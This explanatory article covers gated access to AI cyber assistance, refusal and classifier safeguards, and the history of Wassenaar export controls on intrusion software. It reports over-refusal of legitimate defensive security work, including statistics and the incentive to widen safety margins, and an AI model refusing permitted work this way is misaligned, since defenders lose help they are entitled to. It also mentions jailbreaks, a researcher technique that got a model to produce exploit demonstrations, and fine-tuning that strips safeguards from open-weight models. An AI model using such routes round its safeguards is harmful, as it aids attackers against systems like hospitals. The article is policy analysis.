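# Gated Access to Dual-Use AI Cyber Assistance for Security Researchers

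## Why security work and attacks look alike to an AI model

Gated access to AI cyber assistance means giving some users of an AI model more help with computer security than others. The company that runs the model asks applicants who they are, what they work on or whose permission they have. If it accepts them, it loosens safeguards that would otherwise block part of their work. The practice exists because AI models have become good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said its Claude Mythos 5 was better at both than all but the most skilled human experts.

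People who protect computers and people who break into them both want an AI model's help. Security workers call this help dual-use because the same technical content serves both defense and attack.

### A flaw in a hospital's login page

Suppose a hospital runs a web page where doctors sign in to see patient records. The program behind the page passes whatever a visitor types in the name box to the database without checking it. A visitor who types a fragment of a database command instead of a name can get in without a password.

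The missing check is a vulnerability. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST gives more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of them some version of a weakness that a hostile party could exploit or trigger. The fragment that opens the page is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, in this case entry to the records. A vulnerability can sit in a program for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and much of the argument about AI models concerns how much they reduce the time and cost of that step.

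Several kinds of security work involve finding a flaw like this one. In a penetration test, the hospital hires someone to attack its systems, with permission, to find the weak points. According to NIST's entry for *penetration testing*, this often means real attacks on real systems and data, with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized" to emulate an adversary. A red team might enter through the login page and then try to reach the pharmacy system, partly to see whether anyone notices. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them within published rules.

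Other work starts after a break-in. Incident response teams find out what the intruder touched, shut them out and get the hospital running again. Malware analysts take apart malicious programs, such as one the intruder left on the hospital's server, to learn what they do. Responders and analysts may never attack anything, but they spend their days reading attack code and asking how it works.

Hospital software is a realistic target for this kind of search. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google said its new model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

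### The same words from four people

People with different purposes could send an AI model the same request, word for word. For example, they could give it the code of a login page and ask it to find a way past the login and show that the method works. A penetration tester might send this with a hospital's signed permission. The programmer who maintains the login software might want to learn whether a reported bug is bad enough to fix that night. A student might be working on a practice page on her own laptop, and a criminal might plan to copy the hospital's patient records and sell them.

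The four people differ in ways the message doesn't show. The tester has the hospital's permission, the burglar has none, and the student doesn't need any. Their purposes also differ, but the model can't read those from a piece of code. The largest difference is what each person does with the answer, which happens after the model has given it. The maintainer writes a patch, while the burglar attacks the hospital's website. A correct answer would be the same for both, so improving the model's technical understanding does not solve the problem.

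OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code," a request that could begin either a repair or an attack. The word "my" is weak evidence of ownership, since anyone can paste in someone else's code. Anthropic makes a similar point about professional testing when describing the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. It says context distinguishes a legitimate attack exercise: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

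Users who explain that their security work is legitimate can make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused 2,390 requests that students had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. Every request was legitimate, because the competition is a sanctioned contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included a claim such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of requests without one. When the researchers reworded the first group of requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

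These rates describe old models and don't predict what a model of late 2026 will refuse, but the explanation that Campbell and colleagues offer has held up better. Attackers often begin with a false claim of authority, so a model may learn in training to treat the claim itself as a warning. Campbell and colleagues count this as a failure, and for the students it was one. But an attacker can easily type the same claim. A model that accepted it without proof would help anyone who made it, while a model that ignored it would disregard the most important fact, which is whether the user has permission. For permission to count, the developer has to learn of it outside the conversation.

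In the same study, the researchers trained a simple program to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.827 when given a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning, but only 0.572 when given just the presence of attack vocabulary and authorization claims. The refusals therefore depended on more than forbidden words. The models had apparently learned to recognize requests close in meaning to attacks, and these include much honest security work. For example, a defender who asks how an intruder's program survives a restart is asking essentially the same question as someone writing such a program.

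### What can stop a request

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, several safeguards can block a request, and users often cannot tell which one did.

A model refusal comes from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. The response is either an outright refusal or an answer too vague to use. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords.

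A classifier block comes from a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and can stop the exchange regardless of what the model would have done. The developer can choose how cautious this classifier is. Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that its classifier blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get past. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When it put the model back into service, Anthropic acknowledged that the wider margin had caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

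A test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows why it matters whether a refusal comes from system-level safeguards or from the model's own training. OpenAI assembled requests for higher-risk security work, including bypassing a login and gaining more rights on a machine than an account should have. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards removed, as they are for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference for these requests because the general model's training still led it to refuse.

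These figures mean that a developer who wants to help the hospital's tester may have to supply a different model as well as switch off a filter. They do not mean that the outer screen blocks little in general, because OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with the most attack-like tasks. OpenAI says its system-level safeguards also block legitimate defensive work.

Account checks concern the person or organization behind the request. The developer may ask for an identity document or proof of a business, and then attach permissions to the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for its looser settings covers a specific person or service using a specific model in a specific project, so an outsider can't get access just by knowing a restricted model's name.

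Monitoring tracks behavior over time because a question about a login page is much more suspicious when it is repeated for forty hospitals in one night. When suspicious activity on an account passes a set threshold, OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews the activity. If a customer company has not given each user a separate identifier, one user's activity can cause the whole company to lose access. Users can ask OpenAI to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends, and OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate research will sometimes be flagged.

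Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its scheme for vetted security workers, requires most members to let the company retain their data, because monitoring needs records. Anthropic warns approved users that its models may still refuse work that their approval allows, and that its classifiers may still block it.

### Models without a gate

Everything in the last few paragraphs applies only when the developer runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produced), and anyone with suitable machines can run a copy. The user of that copy has no account to suspend and leaves no record with the developer. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but the user can leave it switched off, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as trivial.

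Of the safeguards above, only the trained refusal is part of the published file, and users can train it away. Enough fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the user's choosing, will undo the safeguards of any model. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Other attackers don't have to repeat the work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that whoever removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy, and that the original developer can neither detect the misuse nor trace it to a source. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can patch or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

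The largest open-weight models take expertise to run and fine-tune, so the same framework predicts that the risk from them will come mainly from well-resourced attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and identifies the highly motivated few as the concern. These limits make casual misuse somewhat less worrying, but they offer very little protection against a ransomware gang.

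*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months. Gating a closed model can therefore keep an ability from attackers only until an open model offers it, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders fix in the meantime.

### Three policies, and five ways to choose

A developer that does run its own model can serve everyone, refuse everyone or serve some.

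There is a respectable argument for serving everyone. Anthropic cites a view long held among security workers that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. This argument is strongest for work like finding and reporting a flaw in a login page. It is much weaker for a finished exploit, and Anthropic blocks the automatic production of exploits on Fable 5 while still allowing much ordinary flaw-finding.

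Blanket refusal denies the model's help to attackers, but also to defenders such as a hospital's security tester. Defenders may lose more. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can pick a model without safeguards or fine-tune the refusals away, while defenders work under company rules and have to use the safeguarded product. How far that is true depends on how good the attackers' alternatives are.

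Serving only some users is meant to help security testers without helping attackers, but it requires the developer to decide who qualifies, which the other policies avoid. A developer can also apply different policies to different tasks. It can refuse ransomware requests from everyone, help everyone read their server logs, and limit help with the contested work in between to approved users. In late 2026, the leading developers all use some form of gated access. OpenAI provides it through Daybreak, Anthropic through its verification program, and Google through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* for vetted organizations.

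A gate can make the choice on five grounds. One is the tool itself, where the developer or a government restricts a kind of software or a specially trained model because of what it can do, as export controls on intrusion software try to. Such a rule is easy to state, but it doesn't separate testers from attackers, because both would use the same exploit for the login page.

A gate can also judge the technical content of a request. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They propose that developers weigh the risk of an answer against its defensive benefit, without relying on the user's stated intent. Under this approach, a model might explain the missing check in the login code but refuse to provide a polished tool for breaking into many hospitals.

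Authorization means permission from someone with authority over the system, within a stated scope and time. This definition covers the hired tester but not a patient who has no contract with the hospital, notices its login page malfunctioning, and wants to understand the fault well enough to report it.

A good-faith standard would include that patient, because it covers anyone who looks for flaws in order to get them fixed and avoids harm along the way, with or without prior permission. But it is hard for an AI developer to apply, because most of the evidence of good faith (the private report, the untouched records) appears only after the model has helped.

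Identity is the easiest basis for access for a developer to check in advance, using a researcher's name, employer, professional certificates and record of reported flaws. It ties a request to someone who can lose access, or a career, for abusing it. But it doesn't establish that a particular job is authorized, and a certified tester with a spotless record can still use the model to attack a hospital that never hired her.

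## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments faced the problem of dual-use cyber tools well before AI developers did. In December 2013, the members of an export-control group called the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict trade in commercial spyware. They tried to define the software by what it does, but security researchers protested that the definition also covered their own work. The members narrowed it in 2017, and the United States put a version with further exceptions into force in 2022.

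### What the members agreed to control

The Arrangement dates from 1996, when it succeeded the Cold War body that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) counts 42 members. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which here means goods with both civilian and military applications. Each member requires its exporters to get a license before sending a listed item abroad. Governments can grant as many licenses as they like, so the requirement is not a ban.

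Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement issue export licenses themselves, acting "on the basis of national discretion", in the Arrangement's own description. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) treats this voluntary character as the Arrangement's central problem. Members cannot review and block one another's exports, as members of its Cold War predecessor could. A supplier that fails to get a license in one country may be able to ship through a subsidiary in another. Brazil, China and Israel were still not members in 2019.

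The 2013 additions came from French and British proposals and took the industry by surprise, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) recounts the spyware sales that prompted them. The French company Amesys had exported an interception system called Eagle to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Researchers had found FinFisher, a program that takes over a target's computer, in several countries with a record of human rights abuses. In Bahrain, someone had allegedly used it against 77 computers, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians. The members responded to the Libyan case with a control on network-monitoring systems, which caused little dispute, and to programs like FinFisher with the control on items related to "intrusion software".

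### Inside the definition

To count as intrusion software, a program must get past a device's defenses and must also do something to the device.

Intrusion software must be specifically built or altered to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the technical notes on both terms. Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep code running safely, such as Data Execution Prevention, which stops a computer from treating stored data as instructions, and sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. These defenses can be on any device that connects to a network, including a phone or a smart meter.

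A program meets the definition's effects requirement if it extracts data from the device, changes data on it, or alters "the standard execution path" of another program so that outside instructions can run. An ordinary program follows the steps its developers wrote, and many exploits work by making it run the attacker's instructions instead.

Notes to the definition exempt debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (programs that run virtual computers), copy-protection software, and software for tracking or recovering a device.

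The database fragment that gets past the hospital's login page would probably not qualify as intrusion software. It extracts data, but it doesn't evade antivirus products or defeat the kind of countermeasures described in the notes, because the page fails to check what visitors type. An exploit that defeats the memory protections of a fully updated browser would easily qualify, even if it only opens the calculator. The definition therefore depends on an attack's technique rather than the harm it causes. According to US guidance from 2015, it did not cover malware built purely to destroy systems.

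The definition does not depend on who runs the program or whether the device's owner agreed. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, made this point in a public comment to the US government. He wrote that antivirus products use some of the same techniques as malware to hide in a system and intercept its data. An inspector looking only at the code's structure would be unlikely to tell the two apart.

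The members controlled the systems, equipment and software used for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software, a term that in export law chiefly means technical information. FinFisher is an example of what the drafters had in mind. The program on the victim's computer is the intrusion software, and the controlled product is the rest of what the customer buys, including the tools for sending commands to the program and for planting it through USB sticks, fake websites and fake updates.

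British officials told Privacy International that they took the indirect approach because a control on intrusion software itself would have obstructed researchers who share malware samples. They said it might also have required a traveler with an infected laptop to get an export license to cross a border.

### A testing framework, an exploit and an update

The approach fits FinFisher well but ordinary security work much less well. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, published an FAQ that covered borderline cases. Bratus quoted the answers at length and disputed most of them.

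A penetration-testing framework is a toolkit that helps a hired tester assemble exploits, deliver them and control the machines they compromise. Because people design these frameworks to generate and deliver intrusion software, the software control covers them on almost any reading, and the Bureau said so in its proposal. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on how the maker distributes the product. Published software is exempt, so a free framework can be exported anywhere. Under the Bureau's proposal, exporting a commercial product such as Canvas would have required a license, even between two offices of the same company.

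Bratus relayed an example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of the testing company Core Security Technologies. A foreign subsidiary of an American corporation wants to use Canvas to learn which of its 3,000 devices are vulnerable to a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters has already bought the product, but getting a license to send it to the subsidiary could take days or weeks, during which attackers can exploit the flaw.

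Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's software and writes a proof-of-concept exploit. The Bureau answered that she could send the exploit to the company without a license, because exploits were not on the list. But if she also explained how the exploit worked, and neither side meant to publish the information, the explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software. Publishing everything would have avoided the problem, since published information is exempt. The rule would thus have favored public disclosure over private reporting, the reverse of what coordinated disclosure tries to achieve. Bratus wrote that a vendor without such an explanation often produces a patch that stops the one exploit but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

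A security update can also meet the part of the definition about effects, because it can change a program's execution path with instructions from outside. The Bureau replied that automatic updaters interact with a device's protections but do not defeat them. This is a fair answer for a company that updates its own product. It works less well for third parties who patch software that its maker no longer supports, such as the control systems of power plants, which can stay in service for 20 years or more. Bratus argued that these patches have to break the original program's integrity checks to work. Such a patch differs from an attack in that the owner wants it, but the 2013 definition did not depend on the owner's wishes.

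### The American proposal of May 2015

European Union members applied the new controls from the start of 2015. The United States did not publish a draft rule until May 20 of that year, and it allowed two months for comments. In the draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it did not know what the rule's impact would be.

The draft required a license for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond exports for the US government. American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, so he expected the license requirement to apply to conversations in his laboratory.

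The Bureau promised to look favorably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to commercial partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors. Applicants would have to describe what their product did and supply parts of its source code on request.

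The draft's harshest term was "a policy of presumptive denial" for items that had or supported zero-day or rootkit capabilities. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a rootkit is software that hides in a system and changes how the system behaves. According to the later FAQ, a zero-day exploit needed no license on its own, but the Bureau would presume that a product built to deliver one was "offensive by design". Bratus objected that both terms are jargon. "Zero-day" can mean new to the vendor, new to the target or new to science, and antivirus companies have also used rootkit techniques.

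Under the FAQ, security workers could have exchanged single exploits freely but would have needed a license for a toolkit that generates them, even though, as Bratus pointed out, such a toolkit may be little more than a folder of exploits with some simple scripts.

The Bureau received almost 300 comments, which it later grouped around three complaints (Federal Register, 2021). Many commenters said that the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. Many said that licensing would heavily burden transactions that improve security, and many feared that the control on technology could cripple research. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), the critics included the security companies Symantec and FireEye, independent researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

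Malware sandboxes illustrate the complaint about breadth. A sandbox is a sealed environment where analysts run a captured program and watch what it does. Because sandboxes are designed to communicate with intrusion software, the 2013 wording covered them. Yet the Bureau wrote in its FAQ that it knew of no defensive products, apart from penetration-testing tools, that the rule would cover.

### The case for the controls

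The critics were wrong about some things. Privacy International, which had campaigned for restrictions on spyware exports, argued that most of the reporting had misread the rule. The officials drafting it told the group that they did not intend to restrict the research, development or sale of exploits. They said no one would need a license to report a vulnerability or to present an exploit at a conference in Germany. Experts involved in the original negotiations had similarly told Just Security, a law and policy site, that their targets were the systems that spread and run intrusion software.

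British practice supported this reading. The UK was already applying the same Wassenaar text, and its officials interpreted it as not controlling vulnerability reports, zero-days, software for unlocking phones, or common testing tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input to see whether it breaks.

Privacy International was right about exploits, and the American FAQ supports its position. The group's argument about know-how is weaker. It acknowledged that the American draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research and that some penetration-testing products would need licenses. It also noted that the draft did not offer the Wassenaar lists' exemption for mass-market software. A private explanation of an exploit is not in the public domain, and in Britain it was free from control only because of how officials chose to interpret the entry. Companies are understandably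 reluctant to rely on an official's interpretation when a violation can lead to prosecution.

### Effects on record

The American draft never took effect, so the consequences its critics described, such as canceled training courses and license applications for sandboxes, were only predictions. The 2013 text did apply in other countries, and a few of its effects there are documented.

The best-known case concerns Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into phones. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the manufacturers. HP pulled out of the November 2015 contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the controls. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told Threatpost that the company saw no clear way to get licenses "in real time" as the exploits changed hands. Dragos Ruiu, who organized the contest,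 said that HP had spent $1 million on legal fees, a figure Timpe would not confirm.

This is solid evidence that the controls disrupted useful work, but the disruption was limited. Ruiu went ahead with the contest and looked for another sponsor, and HP still planned to take part in Vancouver the following spring because it found Canada's rules much clearer. The Zero Day Initiative held the contest in Tokyo in November 2017, as Gorenc (2017) announced in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*. That was a month before the Wassenaar members amended the text, so the 2013 wording had not made such a contest impossible in Japan.

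The role of the controls in the other familiar case is more doubtful. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reported on Grant Willcox, an ethical hacking student at Northumbria University in England who had removed several pages from his dissertation. The pages covered exploits that bypassed EMET, a free Microsoft tool that protects programs against memory attacks. Willcox partly blamed the Wassenaar controls. But publishing the code openly would not have violated them, and the university's ethics board had its own rule against releasing exploits. He told Threatpost that the board might have reached the same decision even if it had had time to read the American FAQ. When he asked the British authorities for advice, the first office he contacted referred him to another.

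HP and Willcox each gave something up because they could not tell what the rules required, or could not find out in time. Neither reported that a government had refused a license. Even experts misread the text. Before the Vancouver contest in March 2015, the organizers warned entrants that exploits were "export controlled items" and advised them to consult lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. American and British officials said that year that exploits were not controlled.

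Two cases are few for a measure that was expected to cripple a field. But both were likely to become public, because one involved a famous contest and the other a student who wrote a blog post. Researchers who quietly dropped projects because of legal doubts would not be counted, so the full effect may have been considerably larger.

### The repair of 2017 and the American rule

The Bureau abandoned its draft within months, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reported. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek to have the intrusion software controls removed entirely. That December the American delegation, which now included technical experts from the security community, failed to persuade the other members to agree even to narrow the wording, but it succeeded a year later.

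The new text refers to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it. Directing malware is much narrower than exchanging data with it, so a sandbox that only observes captured malware probably falls outside the export control. A penetration-testing framework still fits the description because it directs the machines it has compromised.

The revision solved more of the problem for the researcher with a foreign vendor, who can now send her explanation along with the exploit. The control no longer covers technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, to get it resolved. Incident response means sharing necessary information about an attack with those responsible for cleaning up after it.

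The members also exempted software that only delivers updates, provided the system's owner or operator has authorized the updates. This added authorization to a text that had previously described only what code does. The definition of intrusion software remained broad, and Hinck doubted that the changes would help legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response.

The United States took nearly four more years to adopt the amended controls. The Bureau published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and published the final rule that May (Federal Register, 2022). The rule requires licenses for the listed items but creates License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports without a license. What an exporter can send depends mainly on the recipient.

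| Recipient | What ACE allows without a license |
|---|---|
| Companies and individuals in most countries, and governments outside Country Group D (states that raise US security or proliferation concerns) | All covered items |
| Companies and individuals in countries of national security concern or under a US arms embargo, such as China | Items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response; items related to intrusion software for US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civil medical institutions |
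| Governments in Country Group D, and anyone acting for them | Nothing, apart from narrow allowances for incident response teams, police and courts in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Anyone in the most heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran | Nothing |

A private hospital in China could therefore receive a commercial testing tool without a license, but a Chinese ministry would need one. Technical explanations exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response don't need the exception, because the 2017 amendment removes them from the control regardless of who receives them.

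Whoever the recipient is, exporters also lose the exception if they know, or have "reason to know", that someone will use the item against an information system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. The 2013 definition had no such test of authorization. Exporters don't have to collect proof of permission for each job, but they can't ignore signs that it is missing. When commenters asked for guidelines on what counts as reason to know, the Bureau referred them to its general advice on knowing one's customer.

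The final rule also closed a loophole that arises when regulators classify by tool. Products with encryption functions fall under a separate exception, so an exporter could have avoided the ban on unauthorized use by adding encryption to a hacking tool. The Bureau therefore added the same ban to the encryption exception.

The interim rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 draft. One company objected that exporters would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before talking to them, and that this would discourage cooperation with bug bounty hunters abroad. The Bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because people working for a restricted government could otherwise obtain the tools on its behalf.

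Other commenters said the definitions of disclosure and incident response were too narrow, because researchers also share information for reasons unrelated to a particular flaw or incident, such as preventing future attacks. The Bureau did not change the definitions. It replied that much of what the commenters had listed, such as information on attackers' techniques, was already outside the control.

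The Bureau expected the rule to add about 170 license applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered a better figure. The estimate covers only the time needed to fill in the forms, about half an hour each. It leaves out the work of deciding whether a license is necessary, which had reportedly cost HP so much.

### Spyware makers under license

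Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold governments a package called Remote Control System for taking over the devices of people under surveillance. It was almost exactly the kind of company the 2013 controls were aimed at, and in 2015 it said it was complying with them. German authorities confirmed that they too had received applications to export spyware.

These facts show that some makers entered the licensing system, but not that they sold less. Italy gave Hacking Team a general license that covered many countries. According to press reports from April 2016, the Italian government then withdrew it, and the company had to seek separate permission for each sale outside the European Union. The controls thus gave Italy a way to stop exports, but until the general license was withdrawn, they also gave the company official approval for its sales.

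Other companies could move to countries outside the Arrangement. VUPEN, a French firm that sold exploits to governments, announced in November 2014 that it was closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, one such country. Israel, also outside the Arrangement, adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically under its own law, but it substantially loosened its license requirements in 2016. Hinck noted in 2018 that revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued after the controls took effect.

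The controls let officials refuse spyware sales, and the results depended on how willing each government was to do so. The record on intrusion software is too weak to support Privacy International's 2015 claim that export controls had "proven to be effective" against sales to the most repressive governments. It also does not support Ruiu's verdict that the controls stopped the good guys and did nothing to the bad ones.

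### From export licenses to AI access

The American rule came to work reasonably well once regulators stopped relying only on a tool's description to decide what to restrict. The description now determines only which products need attention, and how those products are treated depends mostly on their purpose and recipient. An AI developer can take the same approach. For instance, it could explain a flaw to anyone trying to fix it, and require checks on the user only for a finished exploit.

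The "reason to know" standard is also useful because a developer can't verify permission for every request, but it can refuse to continue when a user pastes in a hospital's address and says the hospital must not find out.

Exemptions by purpose are harder to copy. An exporter who falsely claims that a shipment is for incident response risks prosecution, and usually has a contract and an invoice that investigators can examine. A person who types the same claim into a chat window risks very little, so the exemption would need to depend on something the user would not want to lose, such as a verified account.

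The wording of the controls would not transfer well to AI models. It covers software "specially designed" to generate or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose model can write exploits, but its developer built it for many other uses too. A model trained specially for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, fits the description better, but a rule limited to such models would not cover general-purpose ones with similar skills.

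Export licensing and gated access differ most in what happens after approval. A government must decide on an export license before the product ships. When Italy withdrew Hacking Team's license, it could block new sales but couldn't retrieve software that customers already had. The developer of a hosted model keeps the model, so it can monitor how an approved tester uses it and end her access the same day if she moves from her client's network to a stranger's. This lets the developer approve people faster and on less evidence than an export agency could, which would have suited HP, since it needed decisions in minutes. But the user keeps any exploit the model has already written, so ending access quickly is less of a safeguard for requests where a single answer could do serious damage.

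Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, are more like the shipped product. The American rule would also be poorly suited to controlling them, because US export regulations generally don't cover software that its maker has published.

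## Sorting requests by their technical content

The Wassenaar controls classified whole products, and export officials never saw how customers used them. The developer of a hosted AI model sees every request and answer, so it can draw much finer distinctions by judging each request on its technical content.

Sorting requests by their technical content is appealing because it doesn't depend on whether the user's story is true. A criminal who lies about working for a hospital still has to ask for the exploit he wants.

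### Anthropic's four categories

After Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service in July 2026, it published a list of the uses that the model's classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; bypassing antivirus software | Block |
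| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Writing secure code; analyzing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

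Anthropic says prohibited work is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk work can also do great harm, but security professionals do it every day. Anthropic expects to block high-risk work only until it has better ways of limiting access to "known good actors".

The line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. The same request could therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic makes the same comparison in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The rule is sensible because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. But it is hard to apply because the classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find, often before the model has found it.

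### The safety margin

Anthropic screens requests in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model considers the probe's result when deciding whether to block the conversation. On most of its products, Anthropic then sends a request that Fable 5.1 can't answer to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user often gets a weaker answer instead of none.

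No such system can separate the categories perfectly. In simplified terms, the classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Some honest requests will score higher than some malicious ones, so any threshold will miss some misuse, block some honest work, or both. Anthropic deliberately sets its threshold low to create a safety margin.

Suppose users send 100,000 security requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. At one blocking threshold, the classifier catches 90 of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. At a lower threshold, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%. Lowering the threshold therefore stops nine more malicious requests and about 4,000 more honest ones each day. That would be well justified if each of the nine could have helped someone shut down a hospital, but a serious mistake if each would have produced only what a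 search engine offers.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock a single narrow behavior, and a wider margin makes it more likely that this behavior is harmless.

According to Anthropic, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, in June 2026. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It says it then found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

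Although Anthropic considered the work routine and defensive, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

A developer in this position has a strong incentive to set the margin too wide. Even a minor lapse can take its best product off the market, while a wrongly blocked request delays one programmer and rarely makes the news.

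### Changes since Fable 5

Later models keep the four categories, but Anthropic has changed which requests it allows within them. It applied Fable 5's policy to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, except that it let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

Fable 5.1 received the same exception in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Its classifiers still block flaw-finding in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code of the programs they target, so searching binaries for flaws tends to be offensive and searching source code defensive.

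This rule treats possession of the source code as a sign of permission, which is clever but imprecise. Anyone can download open-source code, including someone who plans to attack the program's users. A hospital that wants to check a program it has bought may have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search binaries for innocent reasons.

Moving the line between allowed and blocked requests reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate classifier can reduce both. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at attacks than Fable 5, yet in Anthropic's tests it still blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks. Part of the improvement may come from the change in policy.

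Claude Opus 5.5 followed in late September with the same policy as Opus 5 and a "temporarily wider safety margin", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described safeguards on the company's generally available models that "block most cyber work". Users therefore can't predict from the four categories alone which requests a particular model will answer.

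### Rating requests on five dimensions

Broad categories treat very different requests alike. Linder and colleagues, most of whom worked at the security company Irregular, proposed in February 2026 that developers rate each request on five dimensions instead:

- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack's work that the model would do by complying.
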